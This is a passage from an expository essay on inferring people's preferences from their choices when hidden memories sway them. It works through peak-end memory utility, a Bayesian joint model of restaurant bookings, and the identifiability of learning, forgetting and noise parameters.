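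In this example, the memories she already has don't affect her choice. A stock of memories left over from last summer would add the same amount to her evening whether she took the boat or the curry. It would make her happier without changing her behaviour, so we couldn't infer it from anything she did.

Existing memories do affect choices if a new experience can spoil them. With a peak-end version of $M$, a bad evening can replace the happy ending of a good run. In an example from Minardi and Savochkin, a manager is proud of her last project, which was a triumph. She turns down another project with a positive expected return because it has a 54% chance of failing and leaving her with a bad memory instead. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite Zauberman, Ratner and Kim's finding that people will pass up pleasant experiences to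 protect good memories. They also cite Speer, Bhanji and Delgado's finding that people will give up money to spend time recalling happy events rather than neutral ones. So the woman might be avoiding the Thai restaurant because she once had a perfect evening there, in which case the observer's usual inference from avoidance to dislike would be backwards.

The peak-end version of $M$ also changes how we might judge the cold-water students. The short trial scores about 8.4 for discomfort and the long one about 7, so the memory of the long trial is milder by 1.4. The long trial also adds 30 seconds of pain, at an average level of about 7. If remembering a trial hurts a tenth as much as its score, the milder memory makes up for the extra pain after 25 minutes of remembering. Few people will spend that long thinking about a cold hand, so the students' choice was probably a mistake. But people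 can easily spend more than 25 minutes remembering a difficult birth or a week in intensive care.

### Separating the experience from the memory

The boat's total of 11.95 is part enjoyment on the night and part memory, and an observer would like to know how much of each. An observer who gave the boat a $u$ of 11.95 and no memory value would value the whole four-Friday stream correctly but overvalue any stream that ended with the boat. If nothing comes after tonight, she will have no time to enjoy the memory and will take the curry.

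Minardi and Savochkin use final periods in this way to measure $u$. Choices between gambles in the last period reveal how much better she finds one experience than another while she is having it. Choices about delay reveal the discount factor, $\beta$. If she is indifferent between a curry next Friday and a 90% chance of one tonight, with nothing to follow in either case, $\beta$ is 0.9.

To measure $M$, they offer her a choice between two ways of continuing after the boat. She can have one quiet Friday at home for certain, or take a gamble. With probability $k/(k+1)$ the gamble gives her another Friday with some treat $z$, and otherwise everything stops after the boat. By staying at home she is sure of enjoying the memory, while by gambling she may lose it but may also get the treat. Working through the formula, she is indifferent exactly when

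$$M = k\,u(z)$$

If the treat is a curry worth 8, she is indifferent at $k = 0.5$, which gives a one-in-three chance of continuing. So the memory is worth 4 on that Friday, half as much as the curry.

These comparisons put memories and experiences on the same scale, which is why Minardi and Savochkin can prove a strong uniqueness result. Her choices determine $\beta$ exactly, and they determine $u$ and $M$ except for their shared unit. The observer can double both functions together, but can't move value from one to the other without mispredicting some choice. The observer also can't add a constant to either function, because doing nothing and remembering nothing both count as zero.

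The difficulty is that "everything stops" means the woman dies, because in this theory a stream ends when the person's life does. To learn what the boat is worth as a memory, an observer would have to ask her to choose between a quiet week and a gamble with a two-in-three chance of dying straight after the dance. The theorem assumes that before the first period begins, she has ranked all such gambles over lives of every finite length, and that she can foresee perfectly what each life would leave her to remember. An observer with fifty Fridays of bookings has seen only part of one such life.

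The result also depends on an axiom that Minardi and Savochkin call Risk Preference Consistency, which requires that nothing in her past changes her tastes in the final period. This excludes habits, a liking for variety, and the case in which the woman's engagement makes tonight's dinner at the Italian restaurant better. In the model, she would enjoy the memory just as much at home or over a curry.

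Another axiom excludes pleasure in looking forward. This may be a serious omission, because in *Intertemporal consumption with anticipating, remembering, and experiencing selves* (2024), Cosaert and Potoms found that anticipation was important for explaining what Spanish households bought. If the woman spends a month looking forward to the boat, an observer who relies on the theorem cannot account for that month's pleasure and may attribute some of it to the dance.

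### Weddings, televisions and habits

Economists became interested in memorable consumption because people spend money in ways that are hard to explain with the standard model. *Memorable Consumption* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2016) gives the example of a young couple who spend a quarter of a year's income on their wedding. In the standard model, people spread their enjoyment evenly over time, so the wedding looks like a poor choice. It looks even worse if people also judge each year against the last, because the wedding makes later years seem drab.

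Their explanation is that an experience leaves lasting pleasure only if it is well above what the person is used to. Suppose the woman usually spends £30 on dinner, and a dinner is memorable only if it costs more than one and a half times her usual amount, which is £45. If she spends £100, and that dinner counts for a fifth of what she is used to, her usual amount rises to £44 and the next memorable dinner must cost more than £66. So she does best to save up for an occasional splendid evening, and may even eat more cheaply beforehand to make it stand out. On this account, her regular Friday bookings would leave her with very little to look back on.

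A wedding, like a sofa, gives pleasure for years after the money is spent. But a second identical honeymoon straight after the first would add much less, whereas a new television is as good as the one it replaces, and listening to the radio for a month first doesn't improve it. Wanting memories also differs from having an expensive habit. Someone with the habit suffers when she has to cut back, so she has a reason to keep her spending steady, while someone who wants memories has a reason to let it vary sharply.

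Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite (2020), in *On the Welfare Cost of Consumption Fluctuations*, use a similar threshold but let memories stand in for new experiences. A household's enjoyment depends on $C_m + \zeta M$, where $C_m$ is its present spending on memorable goods, $M$ is its stock of memories and $\zeta$ measures how well a memory replaces a new experience. A family with fresh memories of Greece therefore has less reason to go again soon. In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, by contrast, the pleasure a person already gets from old memories has no effect on her best plan. If memories do replace experiences, an observer can treat the timing of the next holiday as evidence of how much the family still enjoys its memories of the last one.

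Hai and colleagues applied their model to the spending of 28,969 American households between 1980 and 2003. They classed holidays, entertainment, meals out and a few other things as memorable. Together with clothes and jewellery, these made up 18.6% of household spending. In a single year, 97.6% of households had at least one month of unusually high spending on these goods. They estimated that fluctuations caused by unpredictable incomes harm households as much as losing 20.4% of their consumption if holidays are treated like groceries, but 12.3% if households can enjoy their memories between trips.

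The second figure assumes that memory is the reason people spend unevenly, which the data can't establish. Hai and colleagues chose which goods to count as memorable partly by whether people buy them rarely and in large amounts, so that pattern can't also be evidence that memory causes it. A flight to Greece costs the same for a weekend as for a fortnight, and that alone would lead people to take fewer, longer trips. Hai and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a trip can still be memorable even if the price of the flight also affects when people take it.

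### Which self to serve

An observer who had worked out both $u$ and $M$ would still have to decide what to do with them. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) raises this question for doctors. Should a doctor extend a painful procedure so that it ends more gently, if the patient will suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad?

The argument for the experiencing self is that the patient feels every added minute, and the added minutes have no medical benefit. Under a score that ignores duration, an hour of steady pain would also be no worse than a minute of it, which nobody would accept in advance. When the cold-water students preferred the long trial, most of them were wrong about how much it had hurt.

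One argument for favouring the remembering self is that the procedure is over within the hour, while the patient may live with the memory for decades. The memory also influences what patients do next, and more of those with the gentler ending seem to have come back for an examination that can find cancer early. In addition, people who choose the longer version after trying both know what each is like, and we usually trust first-hand experience more than a description.

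The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because remembering is itself an experience. Shardlow and colleagues quote Kahneman's remark that the pleasures and pains of remembering "must surely be counted". An observer who cared only about the experiencing self would therefore still include $M$, and would extend the procedure if the memory would trouble the patient for long enough. The two sides still disagree about whether a person's judgment of her past matters apart from the feelings it gives her. It is hard to see why it should in the case of cold water. But a couple may call their wedding the best day of their lives even though it rained and their feet hurt, and they may be right about what the day meant to them, which adding up their feelings at each moment would not show.

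Explaining everything to the person and asking for a considered judgement may not settle such cases. Kahneman and colleagues noted that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet most people who have tried both versions would pick the longer one. It isn't obvious which preference should take priority.

Russell's idea of comparing future lives like two films has the same problem, because the person judges the films after they end. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short films, some pleasant, such as penguins at play, and some horrible, such as an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Afterwards people rated the films by their peaks and endings, and length had no separate effect. If people judged whole lives the same way, they would give little weight to whether a happy period had lasted five years or fifteen.

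Considered judgements also depend on when the observer asks for them. Shardlow and colleagues asked 325 adults to imagine that they needed one of two treatments for a brain disease. One would cause an hour of intense pain that they would remember, and the other would cause ten hours of it that they would permanently forget. Only 12% of those who imagined the treatment as still to come preferred the ten forgotten hours, compared with 34% of those who imagined that it was over and that they were waiting to find out which one they had had.

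In a second experiment, 89 people considered a treatment that was already in the past. Of these, 47% hoped for the remembered hour, 33% hoped for the ten forgotten ones, and 20% had no preference. Ten of the 29 who hoped for the forgotten hours said that pain they couldn't remember hadn't, in some sense, happened to them. Six of the 42 who hoped for the remembered hour said they would rather not lose parts of their lives, even bad ones. About a quarter of those with a preference said they would never switch, even if their preferred treatment were extended to the longest time offered.

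The pain was imaginary, and people who thought of it as still to come may have been trying to avoid ten hours of dread as well as ten hours of pain. Still, an observer trying to respect these people's considered judgement of both selves would have given many of them a different treatment depending on whether it asked the day before or the day after.

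## A joint model of preferences and memories, and what it assumes

Each forward model described so far predicts where the woman will book, given her tastes and what she remembers. An observer has to reason in the other direction, from her bookings to her tastes, and it can't see her memories. Bayes' rule handles both unknowns at once:

$$P(\theta, m, \psi \mid c, h) \;\propto\; P(c \mid \theta, m)\; P(m \mid h, \psi)\; P(\theta)\; P(\psi)$$

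Here $c$ is the list of her choices and $h$ is her history. The unknowns are her preferences $\theta$, her memory state $m$, and the rules $\psi$ by which she stores and recalls experiences. The rules $\psi$ include the learning rate of the running average and the chance that a bad evening comes to mind.

$P(c \mid \theta, m)$ comes from the forward model, and $P(m \mid h, \psi)$ is the probability that she would have the memories $m$ after what happened to her, if her memory works by the rules $\psi$. $P(\theta)$ and $P(\psi)$ are the priors, which the observer might base on other diners.

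The formula scores every combination of tastes, memories and rules. An assistant booking her birthday dinner mainly needs to know her tastes, so it adds up the scores of all the combinations that share the same tastes:

$$P(\theta \mid c, h) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \sum_{\psi} P(\psi) \sum_{m} P(c \mid \theta, m)\, P(m \mid h, \psi)$$

Statisticians call this summing out $m$ and $\psi$. The observer considers every memory she might have had on a given Friday and gives more weight to the more likely ones, so it never has to decide which one she had.

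### Five Italian bookings

Suppose the observer knows that the woman once had a bad evening at the Thai restaurant. The observer sets the value of the Italian restaurant at 0. The Thai restaurant is worth +2 to the woman if she likes Thai food and −2 if she dislikes it, and the observer thinks these equally likely. She has a 0.3 chance of recalling the bad evening when she books, and recalling it lowers her estimate of the Thai restaurant by 4. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$.

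That leaves four possibilities. To update on one Italian booking, the observer multiplies each possibility's prior probability by the chance that it would lead to such a booking, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Likes Thai? | Recalls the bad evening? | Prior | Chance of booking Italian | After one Italian booking | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 35% | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.002% |
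| Yes | Yes | 15% | 88.1% | 20.9% | 19.2% |
| No | No | 35% | 88.1% | 48.8% | 44.9% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 99.8% | 23.7% | 35.9% |

Adding the first two rows gives the probability that she likes Thai food, which is 28% after one booking. A model that ignores memory gives 12%. The gap is much wider after five Italian bookings, when the joint model still gives 19% and the model that ignores memory gives 0.005%, or about 1 in 22,000.

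The table also shows how her tastes and memories are related. Suppose the observer could ask her, after the fifth booking, whether she had been thinking about the bad evening. If she said yes, the probability that she likes Thai food would rise to 35%. If she said no, it would fall to 0.005%, the same as in the model without memory. Leaving memory out therefore amounts to assuming that she remembers nothing bad.

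The last column assumes that she recalls the bad evening on all five Fridays or on none. If she instead had an independent 0.3 chance of recalling it each Friday, the probability that she likes Thai food would be only 0.8%, because someone who likes Thai food would have to recall the bad evening nearly every Friday to keep booking Italian. So the observer has to know how long a memory stays active as well as how often it comes up.

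Even when her recall stays the same, the probability that she likes Thai food falls to 0.2% in the joint model after fifty Italian bookings in a row. This happens because a woman who remembers the bad evening should still book Thai about one Friday in eight if she likes the food, but almost never if she dislikes it. The probability would stop changing only if the two explanations predicted exactly the same bookings.

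### An earlier model, with beliefs in place of memories

Evans and colleagues had already done this kind of joint inference for false beliefs and temptation. They describe a person by a utility function, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, a noise level like $\beta$, and how strongly she favours immediate rewards. They model the last with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. If $k$ is 1 and a step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, she switches to preferring the $100.

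People can handle this weakness in two ways. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the doughnut shop. Economists would call her naive because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

This explains how the model could favour the café after seeing the doughnut shop chosen in two episodes out of three. In the third episode, the agent reached the café by Beth's longer route. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have had no reason to make the detour, so that one walk is stronger evidence than the count of visits. The figure of 0.59 also depends on how much random noise the observer thinks plausible. When Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, the probability that the agent preferred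 the café rose further.

Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes as the model, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. Other participants saw a single walk and wrote their own explanations. The three explanations that the model rated highest were also the three that people gave most often. One participant suggested that the walker had been heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café.

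The match between 54% and 59% is less impressive than it looks, because the human figure had a margin of error of 7 percentage points and the judges may have been evenly split. The walkers were also figures on a grid, with no real preferences to check the inferences against. The experiments therefore show that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that either is right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is one of their priorities.

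Other researchers have since extended the approach to more kinds of error. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, allow for people who confuse one goal with a similar one, plan badly, or do something they didn't intend. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer a person's preferences from how she rates a robot's behaviour, when she may be mistaken about what the robot can do. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids hardwood floors because it gets stuck on them. An owner who doesn't know this rates it poorly for skipping the living room, although she would have rated it highly if she had known.

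Gong and Zhang also simulated people who believed that a robot's "up" command moved it down. Such a person may give a low rating to a move that takes the robot straight to where she wants it. Gong and Zhang found that a method that assumes her beliefs are correct can learn preferences completely opposite to her real ones.

### What changes when the hidden state is a memory

The existing models can't treat a memory as just another belief, because beliefs in these models mostly follow the present state of the world. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), for example, makes an agent's beliefs at each step depend on the situation at that step, and the version it uses assumes that the agent knows the situation perfectly. The woman's memory state depends on her whole past. If she wrongly thinks a restaurant is open, she will learn otherwise from the sign on the door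 as soon as she arrives, but nothing she could see from the street would correct her memory of the curry.

The memories that come to mind can also change without new evidence. In the model of Evans and colleagues, the walker updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule only when she observes something. The woman might think of the bad evening this Friday, forget it next Friday and think of it again in December. An observer whose model has only beliefs would have to invent new evidence to explain each change.

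Evans and colleagues started with uniform priors, treating every strength of belief within a range as equally likely. An observer inferring memories can use her history to narrow the possibilities, because a memory usually has to come from something that happened. If the observer knows that all seven of her Thai dinners went well, it can't easily explain her avoidance of Thai food by a memory of a terrible one. This makes the memory explanation harder to misuse, provided that the observer knows her history.

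### Knowing what happened to her

An observer that has never heard of the bad evening will assume that she can't be remembering it. After five Italian bookings, it will put the probability that she likes Thai food at 0.005%, however carefully it models her memory. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that when a model omits part of a person's situation, the learned reward can absorb the effects of that person's beliefs or of constraints on what they could do.

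If the observer only suspects that something went wrong, it can sum over possible histories in the same way as it sums over memories. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the bad evening happened. Her overall chance of recalling a bad evening is then 0.15, and after five bookings the observer assigns a 12% probability to her liking Thai food. That is lower than the 19% for an observer that knows about the evening, but still high enough to be worth investigating.

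*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) applies this idea to agents whose surroundings an observer sees only in part, and infers their goals, their beliefs and the course of events together. It keeps the calculation manageable by considering only the starting situations that fit what the observer first sees. There are few of these when the setting is a handful of locked boxes, but an observer could not list every experience the woman might remember, such as food poisoning in Bangkok ten years ago or a story she heard from a colleague last week.

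*Inverse Online Learning* avoids the difficulty by assuming that the observer sees all the information the decision-maker had, which it acknowledges is generally impossible to verify. Even a complete diary might not be enough for the woman, since the joint model requires information about how each evening felt. A cold curry and an hour's wait could make dinner miserable with her parents but very funny with an old friend.

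### Knowing how her memory works

In the worked example, the observer knew the chance of recall, 0.3, without having to infer it. Had the observer used 0.05 instead, it would have put the probability that she likes Thai food at 5% after five bookings. With 0.6, it would have put that probability at 28%.

Being unsure of her chance of recall does less harm than being wrong about it. Suppose the observer thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. As long as her recall stays the same from week to week, only the average of the two matters, so the answer is still 19%. Having the wrong kind of rule makes a bigger difference. In the example, mistaking a lasting memory for one that comes and goes changes the answer from 19% to 0.8%, even with the right chance of recall.

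Psychologists don't yet know which rules are right, even for games as simple as the four-image one Eckstein and colleagues used. A wrong rule could go unnoticed because, as Collins points out, a person who briefly holds the last result in mind and then forgets it can look like someone with a high learning rate. Researchers can't tell the two apart in most simple experiments.

Collins separated them by varying how much people had to remember. The data came from seven datasets covering 594 people. In most of the data, participants learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each of several pictures. With two pictures, they could hold everything in mind and performed almost perfectly, but with six they learned slowly and largely stopped avoiding their earlier mistakes. An observer of restaurant bookings, however, can't vary how many restaurants the woman has to keep track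 of.

Econometricians face the same problem with beliefs, and Rawat and Rust describe the usual solutions. One is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. For the woman, this would mean that her memory gives her an accurate estimate of the Thai restaurant, an assumption the joint model is designed to avoid. Another is to assume that beliefs follow a formula with a few unknown numbers, as $\psi$ does here.

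A third solution works when the observer already knows what people want. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances of winning after serving in different directions, reasonably assuming that a server wants to win the game. If the woman were paid a known amount for each dinner, an observer could learn about her memory in the same way, but the value of an ordinary dinner is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

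### The right choice rule

In the worked example, the value of $\beta$ matters little. With $\beta = 0.25$ the observer would reach 16% after five bookings, and with $\beta = 3$ it would reach 23%. It would be more serious if people chose by some other rule. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that inferring preferences from behaviour alone requires an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, and that the results can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

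Economists interpret the rule differently, and their interpretation helps show what could go wrong. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume people always choose the best option, and that choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects them, such as the woman's headache one Friday or the rain on another. Standard models treat these hidden influences as independent from one choice to the next, mainly to make the calculation easier, according to Rawat and Rust.

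A memory that lasts for months is a hidden influence that violates this assumption. The joint model represents it with a separate variable, $m$, but other lasting influences can still violate the assumption. Her partner may be allergic to peanuts, or she may have set up a standing reservation at the Italian restaurant after the first visit and never thought about it again. If she did set up a reservation, the last four bookings add no evidence, and the observer should have stayed at 28% instead of going down to 19%.

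Habits can have a similar effect without any standing reservation. In Collins's best model, learning had a slow component that strengthened whatever response a person had made to a picture, right or wrong. This component could never have learned the correct answers on its own, and worked only because short-term memory steered people towards good choices, which then became habits. If the woman's Fridays work like this, a bad memory could have put her off Thai food in the spring, and habit could keep her going to the Italian restaurant long after she has forgotten the bad experience.

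People also try things out. Eckstein and colleagues found that their participants often stayed with one image for long runs, averaging 6.9 choices, and sometimes went through all four images in turn, as if checking whether anything had changed. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would infer from such a round that the person valued the four options about equally. If the woman tries four restaurants in four weeks after moving to a new city, she may just be finding out what there is.

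### Keeping tastes and memories apart

In the formula, the probability of a memory depends on her history and her rules of recall, but not on her tastes. This assumption simplifies the calculation but is probably false. As we saw, people tend to remember extreme experiences, and whether a dinner was extreme depends on how much she usually enjoys that kind of food.

Suppose a bad evening stands out more for someone who normally likes Thai food, so that she recalls it with probability 0.5, while someone who dislikes Thai food recalls it with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the probability that a woman who makes five Italian bookings likes Thai food is now 32% instead of 19%, because women who like the food are more likely to be put off by the memory. The observer can correct for this by letting the probability of recall depend on $\theta$ as well, if it knows what that dependence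 is.

Separating the two is harder when the past is part of what she wants. If she goes to the Italian restaurant because she got engaged there, the value of a dinner to her depends on something that happened years ago. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for inferring rewards that depend on the past. It represents these rewards with reward machines, which move between a limited number of states as events happen and give different rewards in each. One state could cover the time before the engagement and another the time after. The method searches for the machine that best explains the behaviour, considering each decision together with what came before it.

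With this greater flexibility, a reward machine could also have one state for before the bad evening and another for after it, with a lower reward for Thai dinners in the second. It would predict her bookings well, but it would represent the effect of a misleading memory as a preference. An assistant that relied on it would have no reason to tell her that the Thai restaurant has a new chef.

If the strong reading of constructed preference is right, her preferences don't exist until she starts thinking about where to eat, so $\theta$ has no settled value for the observer to find. The observer could still calculate a posterior probability for each possible value of $\theta$, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the problem.

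### Assuming that tastes hold still

The joint model uses one $\theta$ for all her choices. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, earlier work on modelling human error, including work by Evans and his co-authors, generally assumes that the way people choose stays fixed over time. This assumption can determine which preferences we infer.

Suppose the woman books the Thai restaurant five times, has a bad evening there on the fifth visit, and then books Italian five times. If her tastes can't change, the first five bookings show that she likes Thai food, and only the memory can explain the rest. The observer will be 99.98% sure that she still likes it. This falls to 82% if there is a 5% chance that her tastes changed after the bad evening, and to 49% if there is a 20% chance. The bookings are the same in each case, so the observer needs to know how often people's tastes change.

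*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of whether preferences stay the same over time. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

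On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. That alone doesn't show that their preferences changed. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, someone with fixed preferences gives the less favoured answer 20% of the time if the two patients are 1.4 units apart in her view, and 6% of the time if they are 2.75 apart. The rule also predicts more changes when a comparison is difficult, as Keswani and colleagues found.

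The way answers varied over time is better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random error shouldn't grow with the gap between sessions. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less consistent than most people's, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers less and less well over time.

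Memories of good or bad results can't explain this drift, because the patients were fictional and participants were never told of any outcomes. Keswani and colleagues also shuffled the order of the details so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeated comparisons. An observer that assumed fixed preferences would therefore have to attribute the changes to noise or to a memory that didn't exist.

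Over two weeks, then, fixed preferences look like a fair approximation for many people and a poor one for some. It's less clear what this implies for restaurants. Food preferences may be more stable, because people have had years to work out what they like, while few of the participants can have spent much time allocating kidneys. But the restaurant choices span a year of Fridays, which gives preferences more time to change.

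Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices why people changed. About half of the participants belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer of the patients' details, which could mean that they had made up their minds about what mattered or were getting tired. An assistant should follow the new preferences in the first case and the old ones in the second.

One response is to allow preferences to change over time and keep inferring them as they do. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated agent that estimates its own current priorities from its recent situation. In one test, the agent had to get food from a queue before its energy ran out, and could wait its turn or push in. It succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for an agent with fixed priorities. In a maze with changing hazards and deadlines, the figures were 59% and 1%.

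These results suggest that changing priorities can be a sensible response to changing circumstances. They don't show that an observer could infer a person's priorities, because the agent was working out which priorities would serve it well, not inferring anyone else's. Cao and colleagues also trained the agent to give less priority to goals it couldn't currently reach. This makes sense for an agent in a maze, but an observer that applied the same principle to the woman would conclude that she stopped wanting Thai food whenever the restaurant was full.

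Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, do take the position of an outside observer. They assume that an agent switches between a small number of fixed reward functions, and they train a neural network to infer from past behaviour which one is active. In their simplest test, a simulated walker heads for one corner of a grid but sometimes runs into barriers. Each encounter raises the chance that it will give up and head for the opposite corner by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%. The observer sees the walker's moves but not the running count of these encounters.

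The network tracked the count well from the moves alone. A rival method, which assumed that each switch depended only on the walker's current goal, predicted the moves almost as accurately but made larger errors about what the walker valued after giving up. Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to the movements of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth and identified three goals: finding water, going home and exploring.

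The count of setbacks is a memory, but the method treats its effect as a change of goal. This is correct for the simulated walker, because Sheng and colleagues programmed it that way. A person who turned back after several blocked roads might still want to reach the far corner but expect the next road to be blocked too. Her moves could look the same as the walker's, but she would set off again if someone told her that the roads had reopened.

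## Why the same choices can fit different preferences

Two people with opposite tastes can make the same bookings. Suppose the woman prefers Thai food to Italian by 2 points but recalls a bad evening that lowers her estimate of the Thai restaurant by 4. She then rates it 2 points below the Italian one. Another woman, who prefers Italian food by 2 points and recalls nothing, would also rate the Thai restaurant 2 points lower, so both would book Italian 88% of the time.

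In the earlier worked example, these two possibilities started with probabilities of 15% and 35%, or odds of 3 to 7. If she books Italian on 44 of the next 50 Fridays, the observer can practically rule out the other two possibilities. But the remaining two predict the same bookings, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 7. The observer will think there is a 30% chance that she likes Thai food, no matter how long this pattern continues.

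*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes the same situation in physics, where two theories with identical predictions are equally useful in practice. The difference matters for preferences, because the two women would enjoy different dinners.

### What would break the tie

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) gives a test of whether a model's parameters are identifiable when people choose by the Boltzmann rule. Only differences between options affect choices, so the observer lists how the options differ on each occasion and checks whether those differences vary independently.

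For the woman, let $\theta$ be how much she likes Thai food compared with Italian, and $m$ the effect of the bad memory. At the old Thai restaurant, every booking depends on $\theta + m$. The observer can learn that the sum is −2, but can't work out both $\theta$ and $m$ from that one equation. To separate them, the observer also needs to see a choice that doesn't depend only on their sum.

| Situation | Chance of booking Italian if she likes Thai food and remembers the bad evening | Chance if she likes Italian food and remembers nothing |
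|---|---|---|
| Now | 88% | 88% |
| The memory has lost half its force | 50% | 88% |
| The memory has gone | 12% | 88% |
| A new Thai restaurant opens | 12% | 88% |

A single booking at the new Thai restaurant would raise the probability that she likes Thai food from 30% to 76%, and a second would raise it to 96%. This assumes that only the old restaurant reminds her of the cold curry. If every Thai menu reminds her of it equally strongly, she will avoid the new place too, and her choices will still fit either preference. The same is true if the memory never fades and no other Thai restaurant opens.

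### Caring more or choosing more carefully

Some ties hold in every situation. Suppose the woman learns by the delta rule, starting from estimates of zero. Let $x_i$ be the quality of her $i$th dinner on some public scale, and let $\rho$ be how much each unit of quality matters to her, so that the dinner is worth $\rho x_i$. After $n$ dinners, her estimate of a restaurant is

$$Q_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\,\rho\, x_i = \rho\, q_n$$

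where $q_n$ is the estimate she would have if $\rho$ were 1. Putting this into the Boltzmann rule gives

$$P(\text{Thai}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\rho\,(q_{\text{Thai}} - q_{\text{Italian}})\big)}$$

The choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ and $\rho$ only through their product, $\beta\rho$. If the restaurants differ by half a unit of quality, a woman with $\rho = 4$ and $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 88% of the time, and so does a woman with $\rho = 1$ and $\beta = 4$. The first woman cares more about dinner but chooses less carefully. The same holds if their first guesses aren't zero, as long as those guesses scale with $\rho$.

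*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) multiplies each reward by a "sensitivity" and has no separate parameter for noise, so one number covers both the effect of reward and the noise in choices. Rawat and Rust set out the economists' version, in which the choice formula divides every value by the typical size of the hidden influences on choice. Doubling both the values and the hidden influences therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

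For many purposes this does no harm. If the woman also dislikes walking, the observer can still work out how many extra minutes she would walk for a better curry, because the same factor multiplies both preferences. It is a problem when an assistant books one table for two people and has to judge which of them cares more about the dinner. It can also be a problem when carelessness varies. If she chooses less carefully after a long week, an observer who holds $\beta$ fixed will conclude that she cares less about food at those times.

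### Learning and forgetting

A higher learning rate with noisier choices can also produce nearly the same early behaviour as a lower learning rate with less noise. If every visit to a restaurant is worth 1 and a learner's first estimate is 0, a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 4$ chooses it over an alternative worth 0 with probabilities of 60%, 68% and 75% after one, two and three visits. For a learner with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 2$, the probabilities are 60%, 67% and 73%. Few experiments are large enough to distinguish these. The gap widens with more visits, and eventually the first learner chooses the better option 98% of the time and the second 88%.

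In the task reported in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the learning rate and the noise setting traded off so strongly that the researchers couldn't estimate both. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everybody, then repeated the analysis with six other values from 0.01 to 0.20 to check that their conclusions didn't depend on the value they chose.

Forgetting can also be confused with learning. Suppose an old dinner loses a share $\alpha$ of its influence each time the woman goes back and a share $\phi$ each Friday she stays away. If she alternates between restaurants, a Thai dinner keeps a fraction $(1-\alpha)(1-\phi)$ of its influence from one Thai visit to the next. That fraction is 0.56 whether she learns at a rate of 0.3 and forgets at 0.2 or the other way round. An observer who measured only how quickly old dinners lose influence couldn't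 tell these two cases apart. Some models, including one in *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency*, avoid this problem by assuming that a single rate governs both learning and forgetting.

Leaving forgetting out of a model can reverse a finding. In *Uncertainty of treatment efficacy moderates placebo effects on reinforcement learning*, people who were most uncertain about a treatment appeared to learn fastest from gains under one model. Under a second model, which included a forgetting rate, the same people updated most slowly and forgot least. The second model's parameters, mainly forgetting and choice noise, explained about 71% of the variation in what the first had treated as random decision noise.

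Researchers can check for such problems by simulating people with known parameters and trying to recover those parameters. *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change* did this for a model in which choosing something makes a person like it more. When the model included forgetting, the correlations between the true and recovered parameters were above 0.4 but not strong.

More data may not help. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, studied students' answers to exercises, where practice raises a student's mastery of a topic and forgetting lowers it. If a student practises steadily, mastery settles at

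$$k^* = \frac{a}{a + \Lambda}$$

where $a$ is the effect of practice and $\Lambda$ the forgetting rate. With $a = 3$ and $\Lambda = 1$, mastery settles at 75%, and it settles at the same level if both numbers double.

Researchers fitted a model of forgetting to data from 25,000 students on 39 topics, and the fitted forgetting rates mostly reflected how often students got each topic wrong. The rates correlated strongly with topic difficulty (0.83), as they would if people forgot hard topics faster. But the correlation hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the order of each student's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting. When they simulated students who all forgot at the same rate, the fitted rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72.

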